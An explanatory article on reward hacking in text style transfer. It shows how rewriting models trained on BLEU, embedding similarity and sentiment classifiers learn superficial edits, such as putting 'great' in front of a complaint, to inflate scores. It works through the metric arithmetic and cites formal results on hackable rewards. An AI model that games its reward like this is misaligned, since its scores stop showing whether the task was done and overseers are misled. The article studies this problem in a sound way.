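# How Text Generators Exploit Automatic Metrics Used as Training Rewards

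## Training a rewriting model on automatic scores

Text style transfer means rewriting a sentence to change one property, such as its sentiment or formality, while keeping the rest of the content the same. Researchers often train systems for this task on automatic scores because human-written examples are scarce. A model trained this way can learn to raise the scores without doing the task.

Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, ran into a clear case. They trained a language model to flip the sentiment of reviews from Yelp, a website where customers rate restaurants and other businesses. Given the complaint "just a frozen patty cooked like a home one", one version of the model returned "great a frozen patty cooked like a home one". The result is ungrammatical, and the diner is still complaining. But eight of the nine words survive, so a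 score that counts shared word sequences comes out at 88 on a scale of 100, and an opening "great" is often enough to make an automatic sentiment classifier answer "positive". A version trained with a different content score wrote "just a great patty cooked like a home one". Most readers would take that as praise, yet its overlap score is only 70.7. (The word "frozen" has gone, and whether that is lost content or the whole point of the exercise is a fair question.)

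### Why people train on scores

The usual way to train a text generator is maximum likelihood. The training data are pairs of an input $x$ and a good human-written output $y$, and training adjusts the model to make each $y$ more probable given its $x$. This method suits translation, since people translate talks and documents anyway. It is harder to use for rewriting angry restaurant reviews as cheerful ones, because people don't normally write both versions.

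Labelled but unpaired text is plentiful. In *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2019) followed the common practice of treating Yelp reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer than three as negative. Liu and colleagues had 266,000 positive and 177,000 negative training texts of this kind, and no pairs. For some tasks, pairs are unpleasant to make as well as expensive. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewrite insults and hate speech into harmless language, and they call the manual annotation of toxic text costly and ethically sensitive. The paired dataset they use has about 11,000 examples.

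Large language models have eased the shortage of paired sentences, but researchers still use automatic scores. In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write the missing half of each pair. They kept a rewrite only if a style classifier assigned it the requested style, and they gave up on a sentence after ten failures. After supervised training on these pairs, the model still handled fine differences in intensity poorly, such as between "positive" and "very positive", so they trained it further on a reward.

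A score can replace the missing example because it needs only the input and the output. Pang (2019), in *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, names three criteria on which evaluations in this field rely, and each has a usual stand-in:

- **Style.** A style classifier, trained on the labelled text, estimates the probability that the output has the target property.
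- **Content.** With no human reference to compare against, researchers commonly measure the overlap between the output and the input. The usual measure is BLEU, which counts shared word sequences; Liu and colleagues call this use of it self-BLEU. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an overview of the field, describes such overlap as a proxy for preserved content.
- **Fluency.** A language model computes the perplexity of the output, a measure of how surprising the text is to that model.

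For a sentence of $T$ words, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives to each word after the words before it. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain it as roughly the number of words between which the model is hesitating at each step. A good model trained on one of their datasets has a perplexity of 50, while an untrained one would be near the size of the vocabulary, about 10,000. Low perplexity serves as a rough sign of fluent text. It is rough partly because the formula averages over the sentence, so a single odd word can hide among eight ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues found that perplexity was not sensitive enough on its own to catch the added "great".

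The number that training pushes a model to increase is the reward, and the scores that go into it are its component scores. In the detoxification system of Yu and colleagues the reward for rewriting a toxic sentence $s$ as $o$ is

$$R(s,o)=\lambda\cdot\mathrm{NonToxic}(o)+\mathrm{Sim}(s,o).$$

The first term is a classifier's probability that $o$ is harmless, the second measures how close the two sentences are in meaning, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

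### How a model learns from a reward

Supervised training calculates how a tiny change to each of the model's parameters would change the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This calculation doesn't work for a reward on finished text, because the text is a string of discrete word choices and a score such as BLEU is not differentiable. REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, instead changes the probabilities of whole outputs. The model samples a rewrite $y$ of an input $x$ from its own distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and the scoring program computes $R(x,y)$. The update then makes $y$ more probable if it scored well and less probable if it scored badly, and the cycle repeats with a new input.

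The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$, which is a sum over all possible outputs of probability times reward. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and the derivative of a probability equals that probability times the derivative of its logarithm. So the gradient is itself an average over the model's own outputs:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

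A few samples give a usable estimate of the gradient. The term $b(x)$ is a baseline, typically an estimate of the average reward. Subtracting it from the reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. As Ranzato and colleagues explain, the update makes a word choice more likely when the reward exceeds the baseline and less likely otherwise.

The reward enters this formula only as a number, so any program that returns a score will do, and nobody has to differentiate the score or know how it arises. This makes the method convenient, but its weakness is that the update carries no information about why an output scored well. The log-probability of a sentence is a sum over its words, and the same reward applies to all of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that it remains hard to know which words were responsible for the reward.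 When "great a frozen patty cooked like a home one" scores above the baseline, the update raises the probability of "great" and the eight copied words alike.

Some systems mix methods. Liu and colleagues used REINFORCE for content and fluency, but they fed the classifier the model's word probabilities instead of sampled words. Gradients could then flow through the classifier to the model, giving each word its own signal.

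REINFORCE also needs a decent starting point. With some 10,000 words to choose from at every step, a randomly initialized model almost never produces a sentence worth rewarding, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge within a reasonable time. Practitioners therefore begin with a model that already writes sensible text. In style transfer, that model has often learned to reproduce its input, and Liu and colleagues include an explicit training term for this. A small change that satisfies the scores without doing the task is then only one word away from copying the input, which probably makes it easy to find by sampling.

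Newer systems differ mostly in how they compute the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Gu and colleagues use, trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network, which is typically about as large as the model itself. Instead, the model writes a group of outputs for each input, 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, replaces $R-b$ and measures an output's value relative to the others for the same input (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

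Suppose a model writes four rewrites of one complaint. Three are genuine attempts that score 0.4, and the fourth is a superficial edit that scores 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the superficial edit gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each genuine attempt gets about −0.6. If the superficial edit had scored 0.41, the advantages would have been the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A small scoring error can therefore steer training if it consistently affects the same kind of output.

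Yu and colleagues train their detoxifier in this way, adding a KL penalty to discourage the model from moving too far from its starting point. None of these refinements changes the reward itself. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* that the choice of algorithm is separate from the problem that bad text can earn a high reward. A better optimiser finds high-scoring text more reliably, whether or not that text is good.

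### When the reward and the task come apart

Reward hacking is raising the reward while the intended task goes no better, or goes worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this can happen. They compare a proxy reward, the one used in training, with a true reward that captures what the designers want. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a text generator means its probabilities for the next word, and $J(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

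$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

The automatic scores are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in the opposite order from a careful reader. For example, suppose policy $\pi$ properly rewrites complaints, while policy $\pi'$ replaces the first word with "great". The scores are hackable if $\pi'$ scores higher but the reader prefers $\pi$.

The paper illustrates this with a cleaning robot. The owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. This proxy reward gives a higher score to a robot that cleans only the attic than to one that cleans both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the second. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy never reverses the owner's preferences. So a proxy can leave things out and still be safe in a small world like this one, where the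 robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

That safety disappears once policies can involve chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy identically. A simple version of the argument assumes that both rewards rate the same policy best and the same policy worst. Choosing between those two policies with a weighted coin toss at the start gives a mixture of them. Any third policy ties with some mixture under the proxy and with some mixture under the true reward. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the third policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable. For an unhackable pair, the two mixtures must therefore always coincide, which makes the two rankings the same.

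Language models choose words by chance, so the theorem makes it harder to hope for an automatic score that is imperfect but harmless. However, a network of fixed size cannot realise every possible policy, and the same paper shows that safe, imperfect proxies always exist for finite sets of policies. The definition of hackability is also symmetric, so it counts a policy that readers would love and the proxy would mark down, even though this does little harm if training never goes near that policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments with hand-made proxies in nine settings, of which five led to hacking. Still, the theorem removes the assurance that a higher score can never mean a worse text.

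Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is an older and looser statement of the same worry: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Reward hacking, broadly defined, also includes reward tampering, where a system corrupts the process that produces the reward, for instance by altering the memory that stores it. Pang and colleagues prefer the term "reward gaming" because it excludes tampering. Skalse and colleagues consider the line between the two somewhat imprecise, but it is easy to draw for a rewriting model, which only outputs sentences and has no access to the classifier's code or the BLEU script. From here on, "reward hacking" means finding sentences that score too well, which is the only kind available to such a model.

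### From evaluation metrics to reward models

Most of the scores that rewriting models exploit began as evaluation metrics for comparing finished systems. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces how they became rewards. In the mid-2010s, researchers noticed that they were training text generators to predict the next word but judging them by BLEU or by ROUGE, a similar overlap score for summaries. To fix this mismatch, Ranzato and colleagues trained directly on the metric for translation, summarisation and image captions, and gained one to three points over ordinary training.

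In their summarisation results, the model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 of the model with no reward training. They took this as a reason to train on whichever metric will be used at test time. It can equally be read as a warning, because a general improvement in the summaries ought to have raised both scores.

Overlap rewards produced disfluent text that scored well. According to Gehrmann, metrics that compare meaning reduced this problem considerably. A separate line of work, which grew out of game playing and robotics, trained reward models on human preferences and used them to tune large language models. Gehrmann argues that a reward model and a learned metric are much the same, since each takes in generated text and scores its quality. They therefore share their faults, and both pick up spurious correlations, such as a preference for long or confident-sounding answers,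 which a generator will exploit during training.

However, the two research communities rarely cite each other's work. By Gehrmann's count, fewer than 10% of references cross from one field to the other. In a small experiment on a reward-model benchmark for hard translation comparisons, CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for the far larger GPT-4o. For Chinese-to-English, CometKiwi scored 59% and GPT-4o 77%. This suggests that the divide leads researchers to overlook useful tools, though it is weaker evidence that those tools are better.

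Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods but keep their scores separate because, by Goodhart's law, a score that has been used as a target can no longer be used as a check. Style transfer papers differ in whether they use separate scores for training and testing. Yu and colleagues reward their model with one toxicity classifier and test it with another, trained on different data, which helps as long as the two classifiers don't have the same blind spots. Gu and colleagues reward closeness to a target on a reading-ease formula, then report improvements of up to 64% over their baselines on that same formula and 41% on the sum of their own style rewards. One of those baselines, GPT-4o-mini, was not trained on either measure.

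## Word-overlap and similarity scores

A content score that compares the output with the input gives full marks to an unchanged copy, so the style classifier has to lower the reward for copying. Training then favours the edits that flip the classifier's decision while reducing the content score least. Often these are small changes that satisfy the component scores without doing the intended task. How the content score is calculated determines how little such an edit reduces it, and partly determines where in the sentence the edit is made.

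### How BLEU counts

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. It compares a candidate translation with one or more references by counting n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens (words or punctuation marks).

The precision $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Clipping limits each n-gram's count to the most times it occurs in any single reference. For example, if the candidate is "the" repeated seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", clipping lowers the single-word precision from 1 to 2/7, because "the" occurs only twice in the reference.

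The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the precisions for lengths one to four and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ the length of the reference. The penalty is necessary because precision alone would give full marks to the two-word translation "of the". There is no separate charge for length in the other direction, since surplus words already lower the precisions.

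Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets. They note that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgement, but that these errors cancel when one compares systems over a corpus. A training reward has to score single sentences, so its errors don't cancel in this way.

Style transfer involves a bigger change, because self-BLEU compares the output with the input instead of a reference. A rewriting model can therefore copy the text it will be compared with, which a translation system can't do at test time because it never receives the reference.

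### Why the new word goes at the front

The complaint about the frozen patty has ten tokens, counting the full stop. Replacing "just" with "great" spoils exactly one n-gram of each length, because the first token belongs to only one pair, one triple and one run of four. The precisions are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7, and most of the terms cancel:

$$\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{1/4}=0.6^{1/4}\approx 0.880.$$

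Replacing "frozen" with "great" also changes one token, but that token sits in two pairs, three triples and three runs of four:

$$\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{7}{9}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7}\right)^{1/4}=0.25^{1/4}\approx 0.707.$$

These scores match the 88.0 and 70.7 that Liu and colleagues published. BLEU scores the ungrammatical version higher only because of the new word's position.

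The result generalises. Put a new word in front of a sentence of $n$ tokens and leave the rest alone. The output has $n+1$ tokens, of which $n$ match. It has $n$ pairs, of which $n-1$ match, and so on up to $n-2$ runs of four, of which $n-3$ match. The brevity penalty is 1 because the output is longer than the input, and the product collapses to

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{n-2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-3}{n-2}\right)^{1/4}=\left(\frac{n-3}{n+1}\right)^{1/4}.$$

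For a sentence of 12 tokens this is 91.2 on the scale of 100. If the same word goes well inside the sentence, with at least three tokens on either side, it creates one unmatched token, two unmatched pairs, three triples and four runs of four. The score is then

$$\left(\tfrac{12}{13}\cdot\tfrac{10}{12}\cdot\tfrac{8}{11}\cdot\tfrac{6}{10}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.761.$$

In long sentences, inserting a word in the interior lowers the score about two and a half times as much as inserting one at the edge, because it spoils ten n-grams instead of four. The full stop is also a token, so a word inserted just before it is not at the edge, and the score is 84.2. The score is 91.2 only when the word is at the very front or in the unusual position after the full stop.

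A sentiment classifier may well react to "great" wherever it appears, leaving the content score to determine its position. BLEU can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also saw a model add words at the front even though its content score ignores position. Generating text from left to right probably contributes, since after the first word the model only has to copy.

They published three pairs of outputs for comparison. The SIM column gives an embedding similarity, explained below.

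| Input | Edit | self-BLEU | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| just a frozen patty cooked like a home one | "great" replaces "just" | 88.0 | 94.6 |
| | "great" replaces "frozen" | 70.7 | 88.5 |
| this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress | "great" added in front | 91.2 | 95.2 |
| | "best" replaces "first" | 64.8 | 81.9 |
| wendy's has been know to be cheap with their drink refills for years | "great" added in front | 93.0 | 97.5 |
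| | "great" replaces "know to be cheap" | 57.2 | 84.9 |

The formula gives 91.2 for the wedding dress and 93.1 for Wendy's, where the published figure is 93.0. The 64.8 looks like an error, as the sentence in the paper works out at 73.5. The Wendy's pair also shows the effect of the brevity penalty. The genuine edit turns four words into one, so the output has 12 tokens against 15, and the penalty of $e^{-0.25}$ cuts a score of 73.5 to 57.2. "Great with their drink refills" is a natural way to reverse the complaint, but its BLEU score falls both because it uses a new word and because it is shorter.

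Short sentences can fare much worse. Luo and colleagues give "The food is awful" as the right way to make "The food is delicious" negative. Counting the full stop, each sentence has five tokens, and the two share no run of four, so the four-token precision is zero and the whole score is zero. Putting "awful" in front of the original sentence scores 76. Practitioners usually smooth the counts to avoid such zeros. A common method adds one to every count for runs of two or more tokens, which gives 53 for the correct rewrite and 80 for the original sentence with "awful" in front.

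### What the counts leave out

Lin's *ROUGE* proposes metrics for evaluating summaries. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate, so it measures recall, while BLEU measures precision. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

If the input serves as the reference, adding "great" to the front of it doesn't lower recall. Every n-gram of the original is still there, so ROUGE-N stays at 100% for every $n$. ROUGE-L recall stays at 100% wherever the word goes. Lin also defines a version of ROUGE-L that balances recall against precision, and the extra word lowers that score slightly.

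Neither family of scores represents meaning. Lin gives the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates share one pair of adjacent words with the reference, "the gunman", so their ROUGE-2 scores are equal. ROUGE-L scores them differently, at 0.75 and 0.5, because it is sensitive to word order over longer distances.

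BLEU gives a synonym no more credit than a random word. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) points out that for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". *Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) adds that this makes BLEU hard to train on, because many different candidates get the same score and a model gets no credit for moving closer to the right meaning until it produces the exact words.

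Self-BLEU also treats "not" like any other word. "This was not my first stop in looking for a wedding dress" contradicts the original, yet it has the same self-BLEU (79.1) as "this was really my first stop", which doesn't. Both score higher than the genuine rewrite with "best" (73.5).

Adding a word at the start of a sentence can change its meaning just as thoroughly. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) provides a set of 31,000 translations with 35 kinds of controlled change, most of them errors. One example adds "power" to the start of "Plants look their best when they are in a natural environment", which turns it into a statement about power plants. The original sentence has 12 tokens, counting the full stop, so the version with "power" would score 91.2, the same as the wedding dress sentence with "great".

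### Averaging word vectors: SIM and SIMILE

Wieting and colleagues designed a translation reward that compares the meaning of sentences, and Liu and colleagues adopted it for style transfer. It splits each sentence into sub-word units (common words and fragments of rarer ones), assigns each unit a vector of 300 numbers, and averages the vectors. The similarity score, SIM, is the cosine of the angle between two sentences' average vectors, so identical sentences score 1.

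The vectors come from training on 16.77 million pairs of paraphrases. If $g(s)$ is the average for sentence $s$, $s'$ is its paraphrase and $t$ is a similar-looking sentence that is not a paraphrase, training reduces

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-\cos(g(s),g(s'))+\cos(g(s),g(t))\big),$$

which pulls the paraphrase closer than the decoy by a margin $\delta$. On the 2016 edition of a standard test of sentence similarity, SIM scored 78.4 for agreement with human ratings, against 61.0 for BLEU. The advantage was smaller on translation quality, at 53.1 against 50.0 on the 2016 data, which Wieting and colleagues put down partly to SIM not measuring fluency.

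One new word barely moves an average. Let $S$ be the sum of a sentence's word vectors, which points in the same direction as their average, and let $v$ be the vector of an added word. If $v$ is unrelated to $S$, meaning at right angles to it, then

$$\cos(S,\,S+v)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+|v|^2/|S|^2}}.$$

If a sentence's $n$ word vectors are unrelated and equal in length, their sum $S$ satisfies $|S|^2=n|v|^2$, and adding a word gives a cosine of $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$ with the original, or 0.96 for 12 tokens. The published figure for the wedding dress example is 95.2. Replacing a word lowers the cosine about twice as much, to $(n-1)/n$, because it removes an old vector as well as adding a new one. Real word vectors are neither unrelated nor equally long, but this simple model explains why adding a word to an intact complaint lowers the score less than rewriting it.

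Word position doesn't affect an average, so SIM removes BLEU's bonus for edits at the edges of a sentence. In the patty example, both edits replace one word, and the simple model would score them equally. The actual scores are 94.6 and 88.5, presumably because "frozen" contributes more to the average than "just". The gap has shrunk from 17.3 points to 6.1, though part of this may be due to SIM's narrower scale. The wrong sentence still scores higher, and the other two pairs follow the same pattern.

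Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, use a similar average that gives rarer words more weight. In their example, a 2017 model by Shen and colleagues rewrites a complaint about a host who led the diners to their table and left without a word. Early in training, the model produced "the food is the best and the food is the", which still had a similarity score of 0.65. A fairly faithful attempt from later in training scored 0.81. Because nonsense can score 0.65, the usable range is narrow, and a difference of 0.06 is larger than it looks.

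Averaging also discards word order. "The gunman kill police" and "police kill the gunman" contain the same units, so their SIM is 1.

Wieting and colleagues found a further gap in early experiments: with SIM alone, nothing stopped a model from learning to write long sentences, often by repeating words. When they penalised only excess length, the penalty favoured short sentences. They settled on a penalty for any difference in length, and called the result SIMILE:

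$$\mathrm{SIMILE}=\mathrm{LP}^{\alpha}\cdot\mathrm{SIM},\qquad \mathrm{LP}=e^{\,1-\max(|r|,|h|)/\min(|r|,|h|)},\qquad \alpha=0.25,$$

where $|r|$ and $|h|$ are the lengths of the reference and the output. Liu and colleagues, who put the input in place of the reference, print the fraction the other way up. That would turn the penalty into a bonus for changing the length, so it is probably a misprint.

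The penalty barely lowers the score of an edit that adds a single word. In the Wendy's example, counting tokens as before, it reduces the one-word edit's score by less than 2% and the genuine edit's by about 6%, because the genuine edit is three tokens shorter than the input. The one-word edit's lead therefore grows from 12.6 points to about 16.

### Matching words in context: BERTScore

BERTScore keeps the words separate. A pretrained language model such as BERT gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it, so "bank" gets different vectors beside "river" and beside "loan". Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other sentence. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine between the vectors of token $i$ in the reference, which has $k$ tokens, and token $j$ in the candidate, which has $m$. Recall $R$, precision $P$ and the combined score $F$ are then

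$$R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j}\,s_{ij},\qquad P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}\,s_{ij},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more. They also provide a rescaling that subtracts a baseline, because even random pairs of sentences score well above zero. The rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change any ranking.

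An exact copy scores 1, since every token matches itself. If "great" is added in front of 12 copied tokens, its best match has a similarity of 0.5, and the other vectors hardly change, then recall stays near 1, precision is 12.5/13, and $F$ is about 0.98. Replacing a word inside the sentence under the same assumption gives 0.96, so the complaint with a word added in front again scores higher.

Scores computed from a language model's vectors depend partly on meaning, but they can depend more on shared words. In *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021) fitted a linear model that predicts BERTScore from human ratings of meaning and from measures of shared words, syntax and word form. On translation data, shared words had a weight of 0.61 and meaning had a weight of 0.27. For BLEURT, which its developers trained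 on human ratings, the weights were 0.30 for shared words and 0.48 for meaning.

Kaster and colleagues then compared true paraphrases that shared few words with the original against copies of the original with the nouns shuffled. The metrics they plotted gave the shuffled copies clearly higher scores. Some of those copies are garbled rather than false (one has a shark injuring a teenager "on dive lobster"), so the test partly measures how the metrics handle bad grammar. On a second set, where the paraphrases also shared most of their words with the original, the metrics scored the paraphrases slightly higher.

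Similarity metrics still handle negation poorly. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, review several studies in which scores from BERT-based metrics, including BERTScore, barely changed when a sentence was negated. They also report that, on the *DEMETR* set, BLEURT-20 has a sensitivity of 0.81 to substituting an unrelated translation, 0.15 to negating the sentence, and 0.09 to replacing a word with its antonym.

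This insensitivity is partly useful in sentiment transfer, where changing "not good" to "good" is often the intended edit and shouldn't lower the content score. In formality transfer or detoxification, losing a "not" is a mistake. The learned scores are still an improvement, since Karpinska and colleagues found that these scores detected planted errors far better than string-matching scores did.

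### Translating back: the reconstruction reward

A different approach avoids comparing the output with the input directly. Luo and colleagues train two models, one from negative to positive and one from positive to negative. The first rewrites $x$ as $y'$, and its content reward is the probability that the second would recover the original from it:

$$R_c=P(x\mid y';\phi),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the second model's parameters. If the rewrite has dropped the food and now discusses a film, the second model has no way to restore the food. Luo and colleagues also tried generating the reconstruction and scoring it with BLEU, but this performed poorly in their system. Pang and Gimpel, who used a closely related training loss, found that it greatly improved the preservation of meaning.

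The reward has no term for wording, so a free paraphrase can score well if it is reversible. But superficial edits are also easy to reverse. To undo "great this was my first stop", the second model only needs to delete a word. To undo "just a great patty", it has to predict that the missing word was "frozen" and not "greasy" or "tiny". An unchanged copy should be easier still, provided the second model tends to leave text alone when it is already in the target style. The two models are also trained together, so in principle one could learn to add a marker and the other to remove it. Liu and colleagues accept that reconstruction tolerates new words better than BLEU does, but warn that it can be only weakly related to how much content is preserved.

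### When the task needs new words

Closeness to the input is a good measure of content only if good rewrites stay close to the input, and people's rewrites often don't. In the Yelp data of Liu and colleagues, the human rewrites have a self-BLEU of 22.5, while the seven systems range from 29.1 to 55.2. For formality, the human figure is 21.5. A model that raises its self-BLEU above the human level is moving further from how people rewrite.

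Human references don't fully solve the problem. Copying the Yelp inputs unchanged scores 22.5 BLEU against the human rewrites, higher than the best of the seven systems, which scores 20.7.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such scores track human ratings of content. For English sentiment transfer, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect, comparing outputs with inputs gave 0.24 for BLEU, 0.39 for ROUGE-L, 0.50 for BERTScore and 0.54 for the cosine of sentence embeddings. The cosine's correlation falls to 0.27 when only the ranking of the outputs counts, which suggests that a few obvious failures account for much of the 0.54. Hiding the style words before comparing the texts lowered BLEU's correlation to 0.21 and the cosine's to 0.36. It would also fail to penalize a generator that copies the input and just adds "great",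 because the output matches the input exactly once that word is hidden.

Those correlations come from ordinary outputs, mostly from general-purpose language models not trained on the scores. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) introduces a harder test of 500 rewrites. Each source sentence has two rewrites, one that changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and one that stays close to the original wording but contains an error. In one example of an error, a headline about the Chinese president having lunch with the Brazilian president has him lunching with the Brazilian first lady instead. On this test, many similarity scores showed no correlation with human judgement.

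Pauli and colleagues conclude that a content score must account for the requested style change, because similarity alone can't distinguish a change of style from a mistake. They designed the test to separate similarity from content, so it exaggerates how badly these scores do on everyday outputs. For scores used as rewards, it is probably more relevant than a test on everyday outputs, because training steers a model towards text that stays close to the input whether or not the content is right.

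## Classifier scores

How small an edit can change the style classifier's answer depends on how the classifier turns words into a probability.

### From words to a probability

Style-transfer systems have often relied on small, fast classifiers. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, presented one called fastText. It looks up a vector for each word, averages the vectors, and applies a linear layer that gives each class a score. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes and $n$ words, this simplifies to

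$$P(\text{positive})=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(w_i)\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $s(w)$ is a single number for each word $w$. A trained two-class fastText model is therefore equivalent to a list of words with a number beside each, positive for words typical of praise and negative for words typical of complaints.

Take the complaint about the frozen patty, "just a frozen patty cooked like a home one", and suppose that its nine words make these contributions to the average (the numbers are invented):

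| Word | Contribution |
|---|---|
| just | −0.5 |
| frozen | −1.2 |
| patty | −0.2 |
| cooked | −0.3 |
| a, like, a, home, one | 0 |
| **Total** | **−2.2** |

The probability of "positive" is $\sigma(-2.2)$, or 0.10. Suppose "great" contributes +3.5. Replacing "just" with "great" raises the total to +1.8 and the probability to 0.86, although all of the diner's complaints remain. Replacing "frozen" instead gives +2.5 and a probability of 0.92. The classifier scores the genuine rewrite only 0.07 higher than the ungrammatical one, while self-BLEU scores the ungrammatical one 0.17 higher.

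As with SIM, averaging discards word order. Joulin and colleagues recovered some of it by adding pairs of adjacent words as features, which raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.8% to 95.7%. A pair such as "not great" can then have its own negative number. This probably does little against the edit above, because the pair "great a" is rare in real reviews. The classifier has few examples of it to learn from, and the single word "great" keeps its full effect.

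A much deeper convolutional network scored 95.7% on Yelp, the same as fastText, so accuracy alone gave little reason to use a bigger model. The network's largest version took over an hour for each pass through the training data, compared with three seconds for fastText.

In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) described another popular design. It slides 300 filters along the sentence, each covering three, four or five words at a time. If $\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1}$ stands for the vectors of the $h$ words starting at position $i$, a filter with weights $\mathbf{w}$ computes

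$$c_i=f(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1}+b),\qquad \hat{c}=\max_i c_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and $f$ a simple non-linear function. Only the maximum $\hat{c}$ goes on to the final layer, which weighs the 300 maxima and outputs a probability.

Each filter covers several words at once, so this network can distinguish "not great" from "great". But the network keeps only each filter's maximum response, so if one filter responds to phrases like "a frozen patty", five such phrases count no more than the strongest of them. One strong phrase of praise may therefore outweigh a long list of complaints.

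Training also teaches classifiers to associate sentiment with words and punctuation that have none of their own. After Kim's network was trained on film reviews, the words with vectors closest to that of the exclamation mark included "lush", "beautiful" and "terrific". This association helps in classifying reviews, because enthusiastic people use exclamation marks. But if the classifier's score were used to reward positive text, a generator could learn to raise the score of a complaint by adding an exclamation mark.

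### Accuracy on ordinary text

Test accuracy is the share of ordinary text samples that a classifier labels correctly. Reviewers almost never begin with "great a frozen patty", so a test set measures almost nothing about how the classifier handles such sentences. But training on a reward is a search for high-scoring text, and it will find the classifier's errors if they are easier to reach than text that deserves a high score.

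Even a low error rate on the model's own outputs gives little protection. Suppose an untrained rewriting model produces 1,000 outputs: 989 obvious failures, 10 unchanged complaints with "great" in front, and one genuine rewrite. A classifier that errs only on the 10 complaints is 99% accurate on this sample. But 10 of the 11 outputs it accepts are failures, and training makes all 11 more probable. The next batch will contain more complaints that begin with "great", so the same classifier will be less accurate on it.

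### Controlled experiments with known errors

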